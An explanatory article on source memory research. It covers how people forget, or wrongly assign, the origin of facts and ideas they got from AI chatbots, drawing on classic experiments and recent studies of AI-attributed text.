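# Source Memory and Chatbots: How People Forget or Mistake Where an AI's Statements Came From

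## How memory works out where information came from

Source memory is memory for where, when, how or from whom a person got a piece of information. Psychologists distinguish it from item memory, the memory of having come across a statement, idea or event before. People often recognise a claim but cannot say where they read it, or they name the wrong place. Few experiments have tested source memory with AI chatbots directly, so most expectations about chatbots rest on older research with human voices, printed words and pictures.

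A woman might ask a chatbot whether she can take a common painkiller with her blood pressure tablets. The chatbot replies that the painkiller can make the tablets work less well. Three weeks later, a friend with the same prescription complains of a headache, and the woman tells her that she knows the painkiller and the tablets do not mix. She does not mention the chatbot, and her remark alone does not show whether she remembers it.

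Her word "know" fits the distinction memory researchers draw between remembering and knowing. *Who Said What?*, a study of memory for several witnesses' accounts, explains that a person can know about something without remembering the event that provided the knowledge. Remembering means consciously recollecting the event, while knowing brings only a sense of familiarity. Most lapses in source memory are harmless. In *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory*, Mitchell and MacPherson (2017) give the example of raving about a new restaurant to the friend who recommended it. They also give a medical example, in which a person remembers taking their heart medicine when they only thought about taking it.

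### Why the fact outlasts its source

Tests of source memory are generally harder than tests of item memory. People can recognise a statement if it seems familiar, but to name its source they need to remember details of the occasion, which they may never have noticed. According to *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, poor attention during learning harms memory for the source more than recognition of the item.

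Two studies in which researchers attributed some of the material to AI show how much better people can remember a statement than its source. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) showed 101 German speakers trivia statements, each on a mock-up of one of six websites, then gave them an unannounced memory test. Using a statistical model that separates remembering from guessing, they estimated a .79 probability of recognising a statement as old or new, but only a .01 probability of remembering which AI website it had come from. For websites with human authors, the probability of remembering the source was .05, so the participants seem to have ignored sources in general.

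König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, gave 774 adults in Germany a short text about nutrition. For about half of them, a sentence directly below the text stated that ChatGPT had written it. Only 41.5% of that half later reported that the text had named AI as its source. Some of the others may have read the note and forgotten it within minutes, since they rated the text and drafted a message to a friend before answering the question about its source. Others probably never took the note in, and people cannot remember a source they did not register.

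Unlike these readers, the woman with the tablets knew at the time what was answering her, because she had opened the chatbot and typed the question herself. Any difficulty she has in identifying the source arises afterwards.

### Reality monitoring and the source monitoring framework

In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye published an account of reality monitoring, their term for how people tell memories of things they perceived from memories of things they only thought or imagined. They proposed that memories of perceived events have, on average, more sensory detail (colours, sounds) and more detail about time and place. Memories of thoughts tend to have more traces of cognitive operations, meaning the mental work of searching, reasoning or forming an image. A person who wonders whether something really happened can therefore examine the memory, taking rich sensory detail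 as a sign that it did and traces of mental work as a sign that they only thought of it.

These are average differences, and the ranges overlap. Some dreams are more vivid than some real experiences, so a person who judges by vividness will usually be right but will sometimes mistake a dream for a real event.

Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay widened this account in 1993 into the source monitoring framework, which covers judgements about any origin a memory might have. Its central claim is that memories carry no label that states their source. People infer the source from whatever features come to mind. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, sort the features into four kinds:

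- context, such as place and time
- sensory qualities, such as colour or pitch
- meaning and emotion
- the cognitive operations involved in thinking about the content

If someone remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, for example, they may conclude that they heard it on the radio and did not see it on television.

A memory's features help identify its source only if the person has expectations about what memories from each source are like. Mitchell and MacPherson describe a person trying to recall whether Chris or Alex told them a joke. Remembering a deep voice points to Chris, but only if the person knows that Chris has the deeper voice. Marcia Johnson and Karen Mitchell, in their encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, add that accurate and inaccurate attributions come from the same mechanism. A misattribution, in which a person assigns a memory to the wrong source, is thus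 an ordinary inference from misleading evidence.

The source of a belief can be unclear even at the moment of learning. *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance* gives the example of someone who watches a weather report and comes to believe that it will rain. The belief might come from the map, the presenter's word or the viewer's own inference from both. People seem to form most beliefs without recording a source, and to work one out later if somebody asks.

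The framework covers three kinds of distinction. Reality monitoring distinguishes what a person perceived from what they imagined or thought, such as whether the chatbot wrote that the painkiller was risky or the woman assumed it. A person may also have to tell one outside source from another, such as the chatbot from the leaflet in the packet. The third distinction is between what a person said or did and what they only thought of saying or doing. The woman might believe she told the chatbot about a kidney problem when she had only meant to, and so trust its answer more than the conversation warranted.

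Raye and Johnson (1980), in *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, found that telling one's own words from another person's was easier than telling apart the words of two other people. Pairs of students took turns saying single words while other students listened. The speakers later identified who had said what better than the listeners did.

### Quick and deliberate judgements

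Most judgements about a source are quick, and psychologists call them heuristic. A person notices that a memory is vivid, or merely familiar, and assigns an origin without reflection. Slower, systematic judgements draw on other knowledge. In an example from *Source Monitoring*, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that week and rejects the memory. People can also use physical evidence. Garrison and colleagues mention a train ticket, which might make a traveller more confident that a remembered journey took place.

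People tend to make the extra effort when a mistake would be serious. The woman is chatting to a friend, so a quick judgement will do. She might think harder if she were about to swallow the painkiller herself, or if the friend asked her how she knew.

People also use general knowledge to judge where information came from, and it can replace memory of the occasion entirely. According to *Source memory for advertisements*, people may choose whichever source is most plausible given the content. For example, they may decide they read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it agrees with that newspaper's politics. This works well unless the statement came from an unexpected source.

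### An experiment with imagined voices

If people infer a memory's origin from its features, then making two sources more alike should make them harder to tell apart, even when people remember the content equally well. Johnson, Foley and Leach (1988) tested this with 24 undergraduates in *The consequences for memory of imagining in another person's voice*. Each student heard an assistant say the names of some familiar objects and imagined other words on cue. One group imagined the words in their own voice, another in the assistant's voice, and a third in the voice of a different person whom they had heard read a short passage.

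The experimenter then chatted with each student for about three minutes before giving a surprise memory test, which mixed the 30 old words with 30 new ones. For each word, the students decided whether they had heard it, whether they had imagined it, or whether it was new.

| Voice in which students imagined words | Old and new words told apart | Right origin, among words recognised as old | Imagined words that students said they had heard |
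|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 84% | 89% | 12% |
| A different person's | 77% | 78% | 17% |
| The speaker's | 80% | 62% | 44% |

The groups differed reliably in their memory for where words came from, but not in recognition. The students who imagined words in the speaker's voice did little better than if they had guessed between "heard" and "imagined", which would be right about half the time. They were more likely to say they had heard an imagined word (44%) than to say correctly that they had imagined it (34%).

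Johnson and colleagues used the result to argue against the idea that the mind tags each memory as "external" or "internal". People might lose such a tag, but they should lose it equally often whatever voice they had imagined. A tag theory therefore can't easily explain why the voice mattered, but the framework can, because voice is one of the features people use to infer a source.

The experiment was small, with seven to nine students in each group, and the gap between the students' own voice and the different person's voice fell just short of statistical significance. A second experiment, in which 15 women heard words on tape and imagined some in their own voice and some in the speaker's, supported the main result. The women gave the right origin 75% of the time when they had imagined words in their own voice and 64% when they had used the speaker's. Both experiments used single words and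 tested people within minutes, which is very different from recalling a paragraph of medical advice after three weeks.

### What the cues predict for a chat

The framework leads to several predictions about conversations with chatbots. These predictions are based on experiments that did not involve AI, and some of them conflict with each other.

A pharmacist's advice comes with a counter, a face and perhaps a queue, any of which may come to mind later. But a chatbot's answers about tablets, holiday plans and a broken boiler all appear in the same typeface in the same window. *Source Monitoring* lists similarity between sources, in meaning or appearance, among the factors that increase errors. The woman should therefore find it hard to tell one chat from another, or a chat from a web page she read on the same phone. Her own part in the exchange should help her more in telling her words from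 the chatbot's, if Raye and Johnson's result for speakers carries over.

A typed chat also has no voice. Johnson and colleagues suspected that telephone calls and letters, where perceptual input is "impoverished", make people especially prone to confuse what others said with what they imagined them saying. Their experiments did not test this directly, and one later result complicates it. Garrison and colleagues had 45 adults study familiar pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy", either seeing or hearing the whole pair or supplying the second word themselves. The participants judged the origin of words more accurately after reading than after listening. The researchers had expected this, because words that people say silently resemble heard words more than printed ones. So the lack of a voice may make a chatbot's statements harder to tell from other written sources but easier to tell from the user's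 own thoughts.

Fluent wording is another reason to expect confusion. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, point out that people can take the ease of processing a text as a sign that they produced it themselves, and that developers build language models to write fluently. They add that AI suggestions fit the user's context and can be edited at once, which may make them feel self-generated. However, Finke, Johnson and Shyi (1988) argued that people can more easily distinguish an image they produced from something they perceived if producing it took considerable effort or reflection. Reading a clear answer takes little effort, so the memory of it should seem to come from outside. The framework does not settle which cue has more influence. Users who argue with the chatbot and rewrite its answer should keep more traces of mental work than those who read one answer and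 close the window.

Finally, a chatbot builds its answer on the user's own prompt. The woman mentions her tablets and her worry, and the reply repeats both. Henkel and Franklin, in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, found that people more often claimed to have perceived an imagined object when it resembled, or was related in meaning to, something they had perceived. These errors increased with the number of similar objects. The closest parallel in a chat is a user who attributes her own thought to the chatbot. If the woman concluded for herself that a different painkiller would be safe, she might later remember the chatbot recommending it. She could also mistake the chatbot's words for her own idea, but these experiments give less support for that error.

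### Four outcomes for the medicine case

When the woman tells her friend that the painkiller and the tablets do not mix, her memory could be in any of four states.

She may remember the source. When asked how she knows, she says a chatbot told her, and she may also recall sitting on the sofa with her phone. Her friend can then decide how much to rely on the answer, which might still be wrong.

Psychologists call it source amnesia when a person is sure of a fact but doesn't know where she learned it. She may say that she must have read it somewhere.

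She may name the wrong outside source, such as her doctor. People who cannot remember a source tend to pick a plausible one, and a doctor is a very plausible source for a warning about medicines. This mistake matters more than naming no source, because it gives a chatbot's answer the authority of a doctor who never said it.

Or she may believe that she worked out the answer herself from what she already knew about her tablets. This error is called cryptomnesia when it involves a new idea rather than a fact.

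The evidence on the direction of errors suggests that this last outcome is less likely than crediting the wrong outside source. In the 1988 experiment, students who had heard a word said they had imagined it only 7% to 12% of the time, whichever voice they were imagining. Garrison and colleagues likewise found that people mistook imagined words for perceived ones more often than the reverse. One proposed reason is the "it had to be you" effect, in which people assume they would remember coming up with something themselves, so when they don't, they credit someone else. A layperson is also unlikely to think up a fact about how two drugs interact. The odds could be different for a slogan or a plan that a user and a chatbot developed together, because the user did some of the thinking.

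The woman's remark to her friend fits all four states, so a researcher would have to ask her where she learned the fact. If she doesn't remember and has to choose from a list of sources with no "I don't know" option, she will guess, and the researcher can't tell a guess of "my doctor" from a sincere false memory of the doctor saying it.

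## Remembering a fact but not its source

The term "source amnesia" comes from research on hypnosis. In 1966 Evans and Thorn described two types of amnesia that can follow a session. In recall amnesia, people cannot remember what happened under hypnosis. In source amnesia, they can answer an obscure question because they learned the answer under hypnosis, but they don't know how they know it. They tend to say they read it somewhere or somebody must have told them.

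Clinicians had seen something similar in patients with memory disorders long before. Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan (1984), in *Retrieval without Recollection*, retell a 1911 report by the psychologist Claparède about a woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder linked to alcoholism. A few minutes after he read her a story, she could sometimes give details of it, but she denied that anyone had read her a story and said the details were only an idea that had passed through her mind.

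A later patient, a young man with a head injury, learned little-known facts from an experimenter, such as that Theodore Roosevelt held the world record for shaking hands. Twenty minutes later he could recall or recognise more than half of the answers, but he remembered the source of those answers only 11% of the time. He usually said he had guessed or had read the answer in a newspaper or magazine. A healthy person who took the same test remembered the source of every answer they got right.

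### Two ways to lose a source

Healthy people forget sources too, but not necessarily in the same way as these patients. Someone may know that one of two coworkers told them about a meeting, but name the wrong one. Schacter and colleagues called this source forgetting. They reserved the term source amnesia for not remembering that either coworker had told them. Earlier research could not compare the two errors. Experimenters had made healthy volunteers choose between the sources in the experiment, so they could not detect source amnesia. Clinicians had used only one source, so their patients had no second source to confuse it with.

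Schacter and colleagues designed an experiment in which people could make both errors. Two experimenters sat at opposite ends of a table and told participants made-up facts about famous and invented people, for example that Bob Hope's father was a fireman. Participants could not have learned these facts anywhere else. The test also included questions with well-known answers, such as what Al Capone did, so that "school" or "television" was sometimes a sensible answer when participants were asked where they had learned a fact.

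Eight patients with severe memory disorders had to recall each fact after only one or four other questions. Twenty-four students heard 54 made-up facts and took the test either 20 minutes or a week later. The table's last three columns show where participants said they had learned the facts they recalled.

| Group and delay | Facts recalled | Right experimenter | Wrong experimenter | Neither experimenter |
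|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, within minutes | 30% | 37% | 24% | 39% |
| Students, 20 minutes | 55% | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Students, one week | 31% | 58% | 36% | 6% |

After a week, the students recalled about as few facts as the patients but had far less source amnesia (6% against 39%), which suggests that weak memory alone does not cause it. Patients who did badly on tests sensitive to frontal lobe damage tended to have more source amnesia, but eight patients are too few to establish a cause.

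The students' main problem was source forgetting, which rose from 12% to 36% over the week. When they credited one of the two experimenters after a week, they chose the right one 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

By analogy, a healthy person who learns a fact from a chatbot should more often confuse that chatbot with another website than forget having looked the fact up at all. But the experiment probably understates how often healthy people forget the occasion entirely. The experimenters told the students to remember who said what, and both experimenters sat in the room during the test. A chatbot user has no such reminder. Schacter and colleagues accept that, after months or years, healthy people might show as much source amnesia as the patients did. For example, few Americans remember who first told them that George Washington was the first president.

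The "neither experimenter" column also combines participants who said they were guessing with those who named a source outside the experiment, like the patient who said she had read in a newspaper that Henry Fonda was allergic to cats. In the medicine case, the woman would fall in this column whether she credited her doctor or didn't know where she got the warning.

### Does the source fade faster than the fact?

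The students forgot many of the facts within a week, as well as many of the sources. Researchers disagree about which kind of memory fades faster, partly because it is hard to design tests that compare the two fairly.

*A comparison of item and source forgetting* (Bornstein and LeCompte, 1995) discusses an experiment by Brown and Halliday in which members of a group took turns naming things such as fruits. Participants later sorted words into those they had said, those others had said and new ones. On an immediate test, for every old word they mistook for new, they made 2.3 errors about who had said a word. After a week the ratio was 3.2 to 1, so Brown and Halliday concluded that people forget the sources of words faster than the words themselves.

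Bornstein and LeCompte objected that this test measured source memory only for words that participants had recognised. The test also ignored new words that participants wrongly called old, so it may have underestimated how much item memory had faded.

In their own experiment, 48 students heard 80 words, half in a man's voice and half in a woman's. For some words, the students chose which of two words had been on the list, and for others, they chose which voice had spoken the word. Guessing would give 50% on either test. The students took both tests immediately and after 30 minutes, two days and a week. They did better with words than with voices overall, but the two scores fell at about the same rate. A second experiment with 66 students, over two days, again found no difference in the rate of forgetting, even when the students had to tell words they had completed themselves from words they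 had seen or heard.

However, Bornstein and LeCompte had told the students to remember the source, not the words. When students in a pilot study tried to remember both words and voices, they were guessing at the voices after just 30 minutes. The pilot seems closer to everyday reading, in which people attend mostly to the content.

*Dissociated Forgetting Patterns in Item Versus Source Memory* reports a more complicated pattern from three experiments with 164 to 210 participants each. The participants studied pictures of objects in different places on a screen. Over about ten minutes, they forgot some of the objects but did not get worse at remembering the places. Over 24 hours, they forgot a good deal of both, and memory for the places declined more once the researchers adjusted for the early loss of objects. This fits a theory that source memory depends on the hippocampus, a brain region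 whose memories resist interference at first but decay over longer periods. Place on a screen is a simple kind of source, though, and people may not forget it the same way they forget who wrote something.

People can also forget a source almost immediately if they do not expect to need it. In *Rapid source forgetting across modalities*, Delooze, Guitard and colleagues (2024) showed online participants a colour word and a coloured square in turn and asked whether they matched. After 48 rounds, they unexpectedly asked for the square's colour or the word instead. Chen and colleagues had earlier found that people often remember both colours but cannot say which came from the square. Delooze and colleagues found rapid forgetting for both squares and words, about a second after people had used them. Perhaps people discard details after finishing a task, but this does not explain why, in the earlier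 study, they remembered the square better when it came first.

None of these experiments involved AI, and they do not establish how quickly chatbot users forget where an answer came from. They do suggest that forgetting depends on what users pay attention to while reading, as well as how long ago they read it.

### An experiment with AI and human websites

Metzger and colleagues wanted to know whether people sort online information into AI-written and human-written without being asked to. They adapted a method that social psychologists introduced in 1978 and have since used to study whether people sort speakers by categories such as gender or age. Someone who forgets which woman made a remark may still remember that a woman made it, so their wrong answers will tend to name other women.

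The 101 participants imagined preparing for a pub quiz by looking things up online. They read short descriptions of six websites, then saw 84 trivia statements on simplified screenshots of those sites. Three sites carried AI-written content, as ChatGPT does, and three carried human-written content, as Wikipedia does. The researchers chose the sites with the help of a pilot study and did not tell participants about the two categories. Each category had 42 statements, chosen so that most people would be unsure whether they were true.

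After an unrelated task, the participants took the surprise test, which mixed the 84 old statements with 42 new ones. For each statement, they either answered "new" or chose one of the six websites.

Suppose the statement "Volleyball was invented in Massachusetts" appeared on ChatGPT's site and a participant chose Gemini, Google's chatbot. The participant named the wrong website but the right category, AI. They may have remembered that an AI wrote the statement and guessed which one, or they may have remembered nothing about the source and guessed at random. They may also not have recognised the statement. The answer is the same in every case, so a simple count of answers cannot show whether participants remembered or guessed.

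### Separating memory from guesswork

Researchers use multinomial processing tree models for this problem. These models measure hidden mental processes that together produce people's answers, as Schmidt, Erdfelder and Heck (2022) explain in *Tutorial on Multinomial Processing Tree Modeling*. The researcher draws a tree with a branch for every route from a question to an answer, and each fork has a probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a route gives the chance of taking it, and adding the chances of all routes that end in the same answer gives the chance of that answer. A computer then finds the probabilities that best fit participants' actual answers.

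For a statement from an AI website, the tree has these forks, with Metzger and colleagues' estimates:

- The participant recognises the statement as old (.79).
- If they recognise it, they remember the exact website (.01).
- If they forget the website, they still remember that it was an AI website (.00).
- If they remember neither, they guess an AI website (.51) or a human one (.49).
- If they do not recognise the statement, they guess that it is old (.45) or new (.55). Those who guess "old" then guess between AI and human websites with the same .51 and .49.

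The next table shows how 1,000 hypothetical statements from AI websites divide among the routes through the tree. It leaves out the route for remembering only the category, because its probability is zero.

| Route | Calculation | Statements | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises it, remembers the website | .79 × .01 | 8 | AI site |
| Recognises it, guesses AI | .79 × .99 × .51 | 399 | AI site |
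| Recognises it, guesses human | .79 × .99 × .49 | 383 | Human site |
| Does not recognise it, guesses old and AI | .21 × .45 × .51 | 48 | AI site |
| Does not recognise it, guesses old and human | .21 × .45 × .49 | 46 | Human site |
| Does not recognise it, guesses new | .21 × .55 | 116 | New |

Participants would attribute 455 of the 1,000 statements to an AI site and 429 to a human site, and call 116 new. They would put 455 of the 1,000 in the right category, but memory for the source would account for only 8 of those correct answers.

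The model predicts a very different pattern of answers with better category memory. If participants had remembered half the time that a statement came from an AI, and nothing else had changed, about 65% of answers would have been "AI site" and 24% "human site". The share of "new" answers would have stayed at 12%, because it depends only on recognising the statement and guessing whether it is old.

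For statements from human websites, the probability of remembering the category was .12, which was statistically distinguishable from zero, while the estimate for AI websites was not. With a probability of .12, the same calculation gives about 50% "human site", 38% "AI site" and 12% "new" answers.

The gap between the two estimates is small compared with their standard errors of .05 and .06, so it does not show that people remember human authors better than AI ones. The researchers also combined all participants' answers before fitting the model, so the estimates can't show whether a few people kept careful track of AI sources while many others did not.

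### Why the participants remembered so little

The participants hardly remembered the individual websites either, so the result is weak evidence about AI in particular. They may have ignored every source, as Metzger and colleagues suggest. The cover story may have encouraged this, because someone preparing for a pub quiz has no reason to remember where the answers came from.

Participants may also have classified some of the websites differently than the researchers did. Someone who did not think of a site as AI-written when reading its description could hardly remember it that way later.

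Another difficulty is that each website went with many unrelated statements. Schacter and colleagues raised the same possibility about their study, in which students had to connect each of two experimenters with dozens of facts. A person who uses one chatbot for everything has even more facts to connect with it. But someone who looks up nearly everything with a chatbot will often be right if they guess that a fact came from it.

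The experiment differed from ordinary chatbot use mainly because nobody had a conversation. The participants did not choose the website, type a question or wait for a reply, as the woman with the blood pressure tablets did. Those actions should give her more cues for remembering the source later, so the estimate of .00 is probably too pessimistic for her. It may apply better to AI text that people see without asking for it, such as a summary above search results.

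Making the source more visible does not guarantee that people will remember it. In the nutrition experiment by König and colleagues, most readers who received the note about ChatGPT did not report it. Of those who received it, 159 said that the text had named its author, and 135 of them (35% of everyone who received the note) could say that it was ChatGPT or an AI. People with more education or more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to get this right. Among readers whose text had no note, 7% also said that it had named an author, so some of the correct "yes" answers may have been guesses. This experiment also used a text rather than a chat, and the readers did not know that they would need to remember the source.

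Only 17 of the 569 participants who wrote the message to a friend mentioned AI, although about half of the whole sample had never seen the note. Some of the others may have remembered the source but not thought it worth mentioning. Either way, the friend would receive the nutrition advice without its source.

Metzger and colleagues planned a follow-up with participants in the United States, in which the sources would stand out more. If people then start to remember which statements came from an AI, the researchers want to find out whether design features such as disclaimers help and whether trust matters. Earlier research on human sources has linked lower trust to stricter source monitoring, so people who distrust AI might keep better track of which statements came from it.

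Researchers have also tested people's memory after real chatbot sessions, but they asked which ideas had been the participants' own and which had involved the AI. To test memory for facts, they would need to let people ask a chatbot their own questions, then give them a surprise test days later. The answer options should include sources outside the experiment as well as "I don't know." Otherwise, researchers could not tell someone who confuses two chatbots from someone who has forgotten the conversation.

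## Taking a chatbot's ideas for one's own

A volunteer planning a fundraiser might ask a chatbot for ten ideas, choose a repair café and spend an evening working out the details. When the committee praises the plan two weeks later, he may believe the idea was his own.

This would be a case of cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism. The review *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013) defines the term strictly, requiring that the person not remember encountering the idea before. Experimenters also count a milder error, in which people remember the conversation but credit themselves with something their partner said. The volunteer might forget that he ever asked the chatbot, or he might remember asking but think that he suggested the repair café himself.

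### Experiments with human partners

Experimental research on cryptomnesia began with Alan Brown and Dana Murphy in 1989. Groups of four students took turns naming examples of categories such as sports, musical instruments and four-legged animals. Each student then tried to recall their own examples (the recall-own task), and finally to think of examples nobody had mentioned (the generate-new task).

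According to a book passage quoted in The Marginalian (2014), 75% of the students listed at least one of someone else's examples as their own, and 70% offered at least one old example as new. Hot Air's *The accidental plagiarist in all of us* (2016) reports that these errors made up only 7% to 9% of all answers, so few students plagiarised often.

Some of the errors may have been guesses, because Brown and Murphy required students to recall as many examples as they had originally given, even if they ran out of memories. In *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016) let people stop when they liked, but people still claimed their partners' answers. In *Simulating performance in unconscious plagiarism*, Lange and Hollins simulated people who guessed whatever came easily to mind, and found that guessing alone could not account for the errors real participants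 made.

The recall-own task requires source memory, but avoiding old ideas in the generate-new task requires only item memory. *Monitoring Source in an Unconscious Plagiarism Paradigm* (Landau and Marsh, 1997) tested this distinction with pairs who solved a puzzle together. People claimed more of their partner's solutions as their own when the two sets were made harder to tell apart, and fewer when they were made easier to tell apart. Neither change affected how often people offered old solutions as new ones.

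In an early study, *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), Marsh and Bower had people take turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles. The participants plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's students had. The computer may not be the reason, because the puzzles differed from the category task in many ways. Finding words in a grid is also very different from discussing a plan, so the result may not apply to chatbots.

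### Improving someone else's idea

Naming a sport takes a second, but people in real disputes over an idea have usually spent a long time developing it. Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005), in *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, therefore added a stage between the group session and the memory test. Participants imagined and rated some of the group's ideas, thought of improvements to others, and only heard others again. A week later, when they tried to recall their own ideas, they claimed other people's ideas more often if they had thought of improvements to them. Imagining an idea did not have this effect.

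In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark (2012) repeated the comparison in two small experiments, with 27 and 29 students. In the first, groups suggested unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a brick or a shoe. In the second, they suggested ways to improve their university course, its facilities, the city centre and student life. For each idea they had to improve, the students wrote three changes that would make it more useful, either to themselves or to someone over 65.

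A week later, the experimenters asked the students to list the ideas they had come up with themselves. They told the students not to guess and let them leave blanks. The table shows how many of the listed ideas came from someone else.

| What students had done with the ideas | Uses for objects | University and city life |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 15.6% | 26.8% |
| Imagined them | 15.6% | 21.7% |
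| Improved them for their own use | 36.6% | 41.5% |
| Improved them for an older person's use | 36.2% | 41.1% |

Perfect and Stark explain the difference with the source monitoring framework. Thinking of an improvement to an idea takes the same kind of mental work as thinking of the idea itself, so it leaves similar traces in memory. When people later find these traces, they conclude that the idea was theirs. Imagining an idea leaves mostly visual traces, which people do not mistake for traces of having thought of it.

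The same group of researchers tested several other explanations. In *Elaboration inflation* (Stark and Perfect, 2006), people who only imagined ideas that another participant had improved did not claim them unusually often, which suggests that added detail does not explain the effect. Nor do people seem to claim ideas because they think they are the best. Perfect and Stark describe an experiment in which participants believed that judges had rated each idea, although the experimenters had assigned the ratings arbitrarily. The ratings did not affect which ideas people recalled as their own, but the number of improvements did. Personal relevance does not explain the effect either, since the students in the table claimed as many ideas that they had adapted for an older person as for themselves. In the 2005 study, a financial reward for avoiding plagiarism did not remove the effect.

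If these findings apply to chatbots, the volunteer who works out the details of the repair café himself should be more likely to claim the idea as his own than one who asks the chatbot for a detailed plan and reads the result. Working on the idea repeatedly should increase the risk. Perfect and Stark report that improving ideas twice led people to plagiarise up to 13 times as many of them as they did without any improvement. But all of this research used human partners, and most of the ideas mattered little to the people who suggested them.

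### The generation effect

Improving an idea also helps people remember it. This is an example of the generation effect, in which people remember material they produced better than material they read or heard. Hollins and colleagues had pairs of students take turns thinking of words that began with letters such as BE or TH. A few minutes later, the students recalled many more of their own words than of their partner's.

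Strengthening a memory does not necessarily make its source clearer. In Perfect and Stark's first experiment, improving ideas helped students recall their own but also led them to claim more of other people's. Of the four ideas that each student had contributed to each condition, they recalled an average of 1.41 if they had done nothing further with them and 2.37 if they had improved them for their own use. The average number of other people's ideas that they claimed as their own rose from 0.26 to 1.37.

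People can use traces of mental work to tell their own ideas from a partner's, unless they have worked on the partner's ideas too. Producing material can therefore help item memory but hurt source memory. Zindulka and colleagues note that this harm occurs when a person's own material closely resembles someone else's.

The generation effect can also cause the opposite error, in which people credit their own ideas to someone else. Most experiments on cryptomnesia could not detect this error because the experimenters never asked participants to recall their partner's ideas. In an experiment by Hollins and colleagues, 40 people took turns in pairs naming members of categories. Later, some tried to recall only their own answers and others only their partner's. Both after a day and after a week, the share of recalled answers that came from the wrong person was about twice as high when people tried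 to recall their partner's answers as when they tried to recall their own.

Participants remembered more of their own ideas than their partner's, so more of their own came to mind when they were trying to think of their partner's. This does not mean that people lose track of their own ideas more easily. After a week, participants put about 27% of the ideas they recalled of their own on the wrong list, compared with 24% of their partner's.

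Improving ideas can change which mistake people make more often about whose they were. Hollins and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Perfect, Field and Jones, in which people exchanged ideas with a partner and then improved half of them. People credited their partner with their own unimproved ideas more often than they claimed their partner's, but the reverse was true of improved ideas. A chatbot user might likewise make either mistake, depending on whether the user or the chatbot later improved the idea.

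### An experiment with a chatbot

Zindulka and colleagues tested both errors with AI. They asked 184 adults in the United States and Britain to suggest solutions to practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans or divide the work on a group essay. Each participant received eight problems and wrote five ideas for each, using one to three keywords per idea. For every other problem, participants had a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini.

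After finishing all 40 ideas, the participants explained each one in a sentence. The chatbot was again available for half of these sentences, so the participants had worked with AI on only the idea, only the sentence, both or neither.

About a week later, the participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on that solution. If they answered yes, they also said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI support. Only 18 of the 184 had guessed beforehand that the second session would involve remembering their earlier work.

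The next table shows the estimated chance, from a regression model, that a typical participant answered correctly. "AI" means the participant used the chatbot for that step.

| Idea and sentence | Recognised the solution | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own idea, own sentence | 98% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI idea, own sentence | 97% | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own idea, AI sentence | 95% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
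| AI idea, AI sentence | 88% | 79.3% | 89.2% |

These estimates are higher than the raw shares of correct answers, which were 65.8% for the source of ideas and 72.8% for the source of sentences.

The first column fits the generation effect. Participants were best at recognising solutions they had thought of and written themselves, and worst at recognising those for which they had used the chatbot twice. When shown a new sentence about a problem they had worked on, they said they remembered it 39% of the time, so a familiar topic was sometimes enough to make them falsely recognise a sentence.

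In a study by Zindulka and colleagues, participants named an idea's source correctly 92.4% of the time with no AI, and 37.7% of the time when the idea came from AI and they wrote the sentence themselves. The researchers report this as a 95% fall in the odds of a correct answer. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so they fell from about 12.2 to 1 (92.4 / 7.6) to about 0.6 to 1 (37.7 / 62.3), or 5% of their original value. The fall in odds sounds more dramatic than the fall in the percentage of correct answers.

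Even so, 37.7% is well below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants who had merely forgotten where these ideas came from should have scored about 50%, so something must have led them towards the wrong answer.

### Remembering the idea or reading the clues

The test may have misled participants because it showed only the sentences, not the original keywords. To say where an idea came from, they had to think back from a sentence to the idea behind it. If the sentence sounded like their own writing, they may have assumed the idea was theirs too.

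One participant used the chatbot to come up with "Resilient Infrastructure" as a way to prepare for extreme weather, then wrote a sentence without AI that promised "top and tough buildings". A chatbot would be unlikely to use that phrase, so the participant could easily recognise their own style when reading the sentence a week later and conclude that they had thought of the whole solution.

The same explanation covers the opposite mistake. When the chatbot had written the sentence, participants often credited AI with an idea they had come up with alone. The pattern is easier to see if the answers are sorted by what participants said rather than by whether they were right, so the next table shows how often they said they had come up with an idea with AI support.

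| | Participant wrote the sentence alone | Participant used AI for the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Own idea | 7.6% | 36.0% |
| AI idea | 37.7% | 79.3% |

Using AI for the sentence influenced participants' answers about where the idea came from almost as much as using AI for the idea did. Using AI for the sentence raised the odds of the answer "with AI" by a factor of six to seven, and using it for the idea raised them by a factor of about seven.

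This also explains why people did better when they had used AI for both steps (79.3% accuracy) than when they had used it for only one. When AI had produced both the idea and the sentence, people who judged the idea's source by the sentence's source got the right answer. If each use of AI independently damaged memory for the idea's source, accuracy should have been lowest in this condition. Someone who remembered nothing about the ideas, but recognised their own writing and assumed that ideas and sentences had the same source, would do very well in the two consistent conditions and very badly in the mixed ones.

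The participants did have some other information, because an idea's true source still clearly affected their answers. They may have remembered working on the idea or judged from its content. A few said they had looked for technical terms or unusually creative ideas, or had asked themselves whether they could have thought of a solution. One credited most of the ocean plastic ideas to themselves because they knew a lot about the topic.

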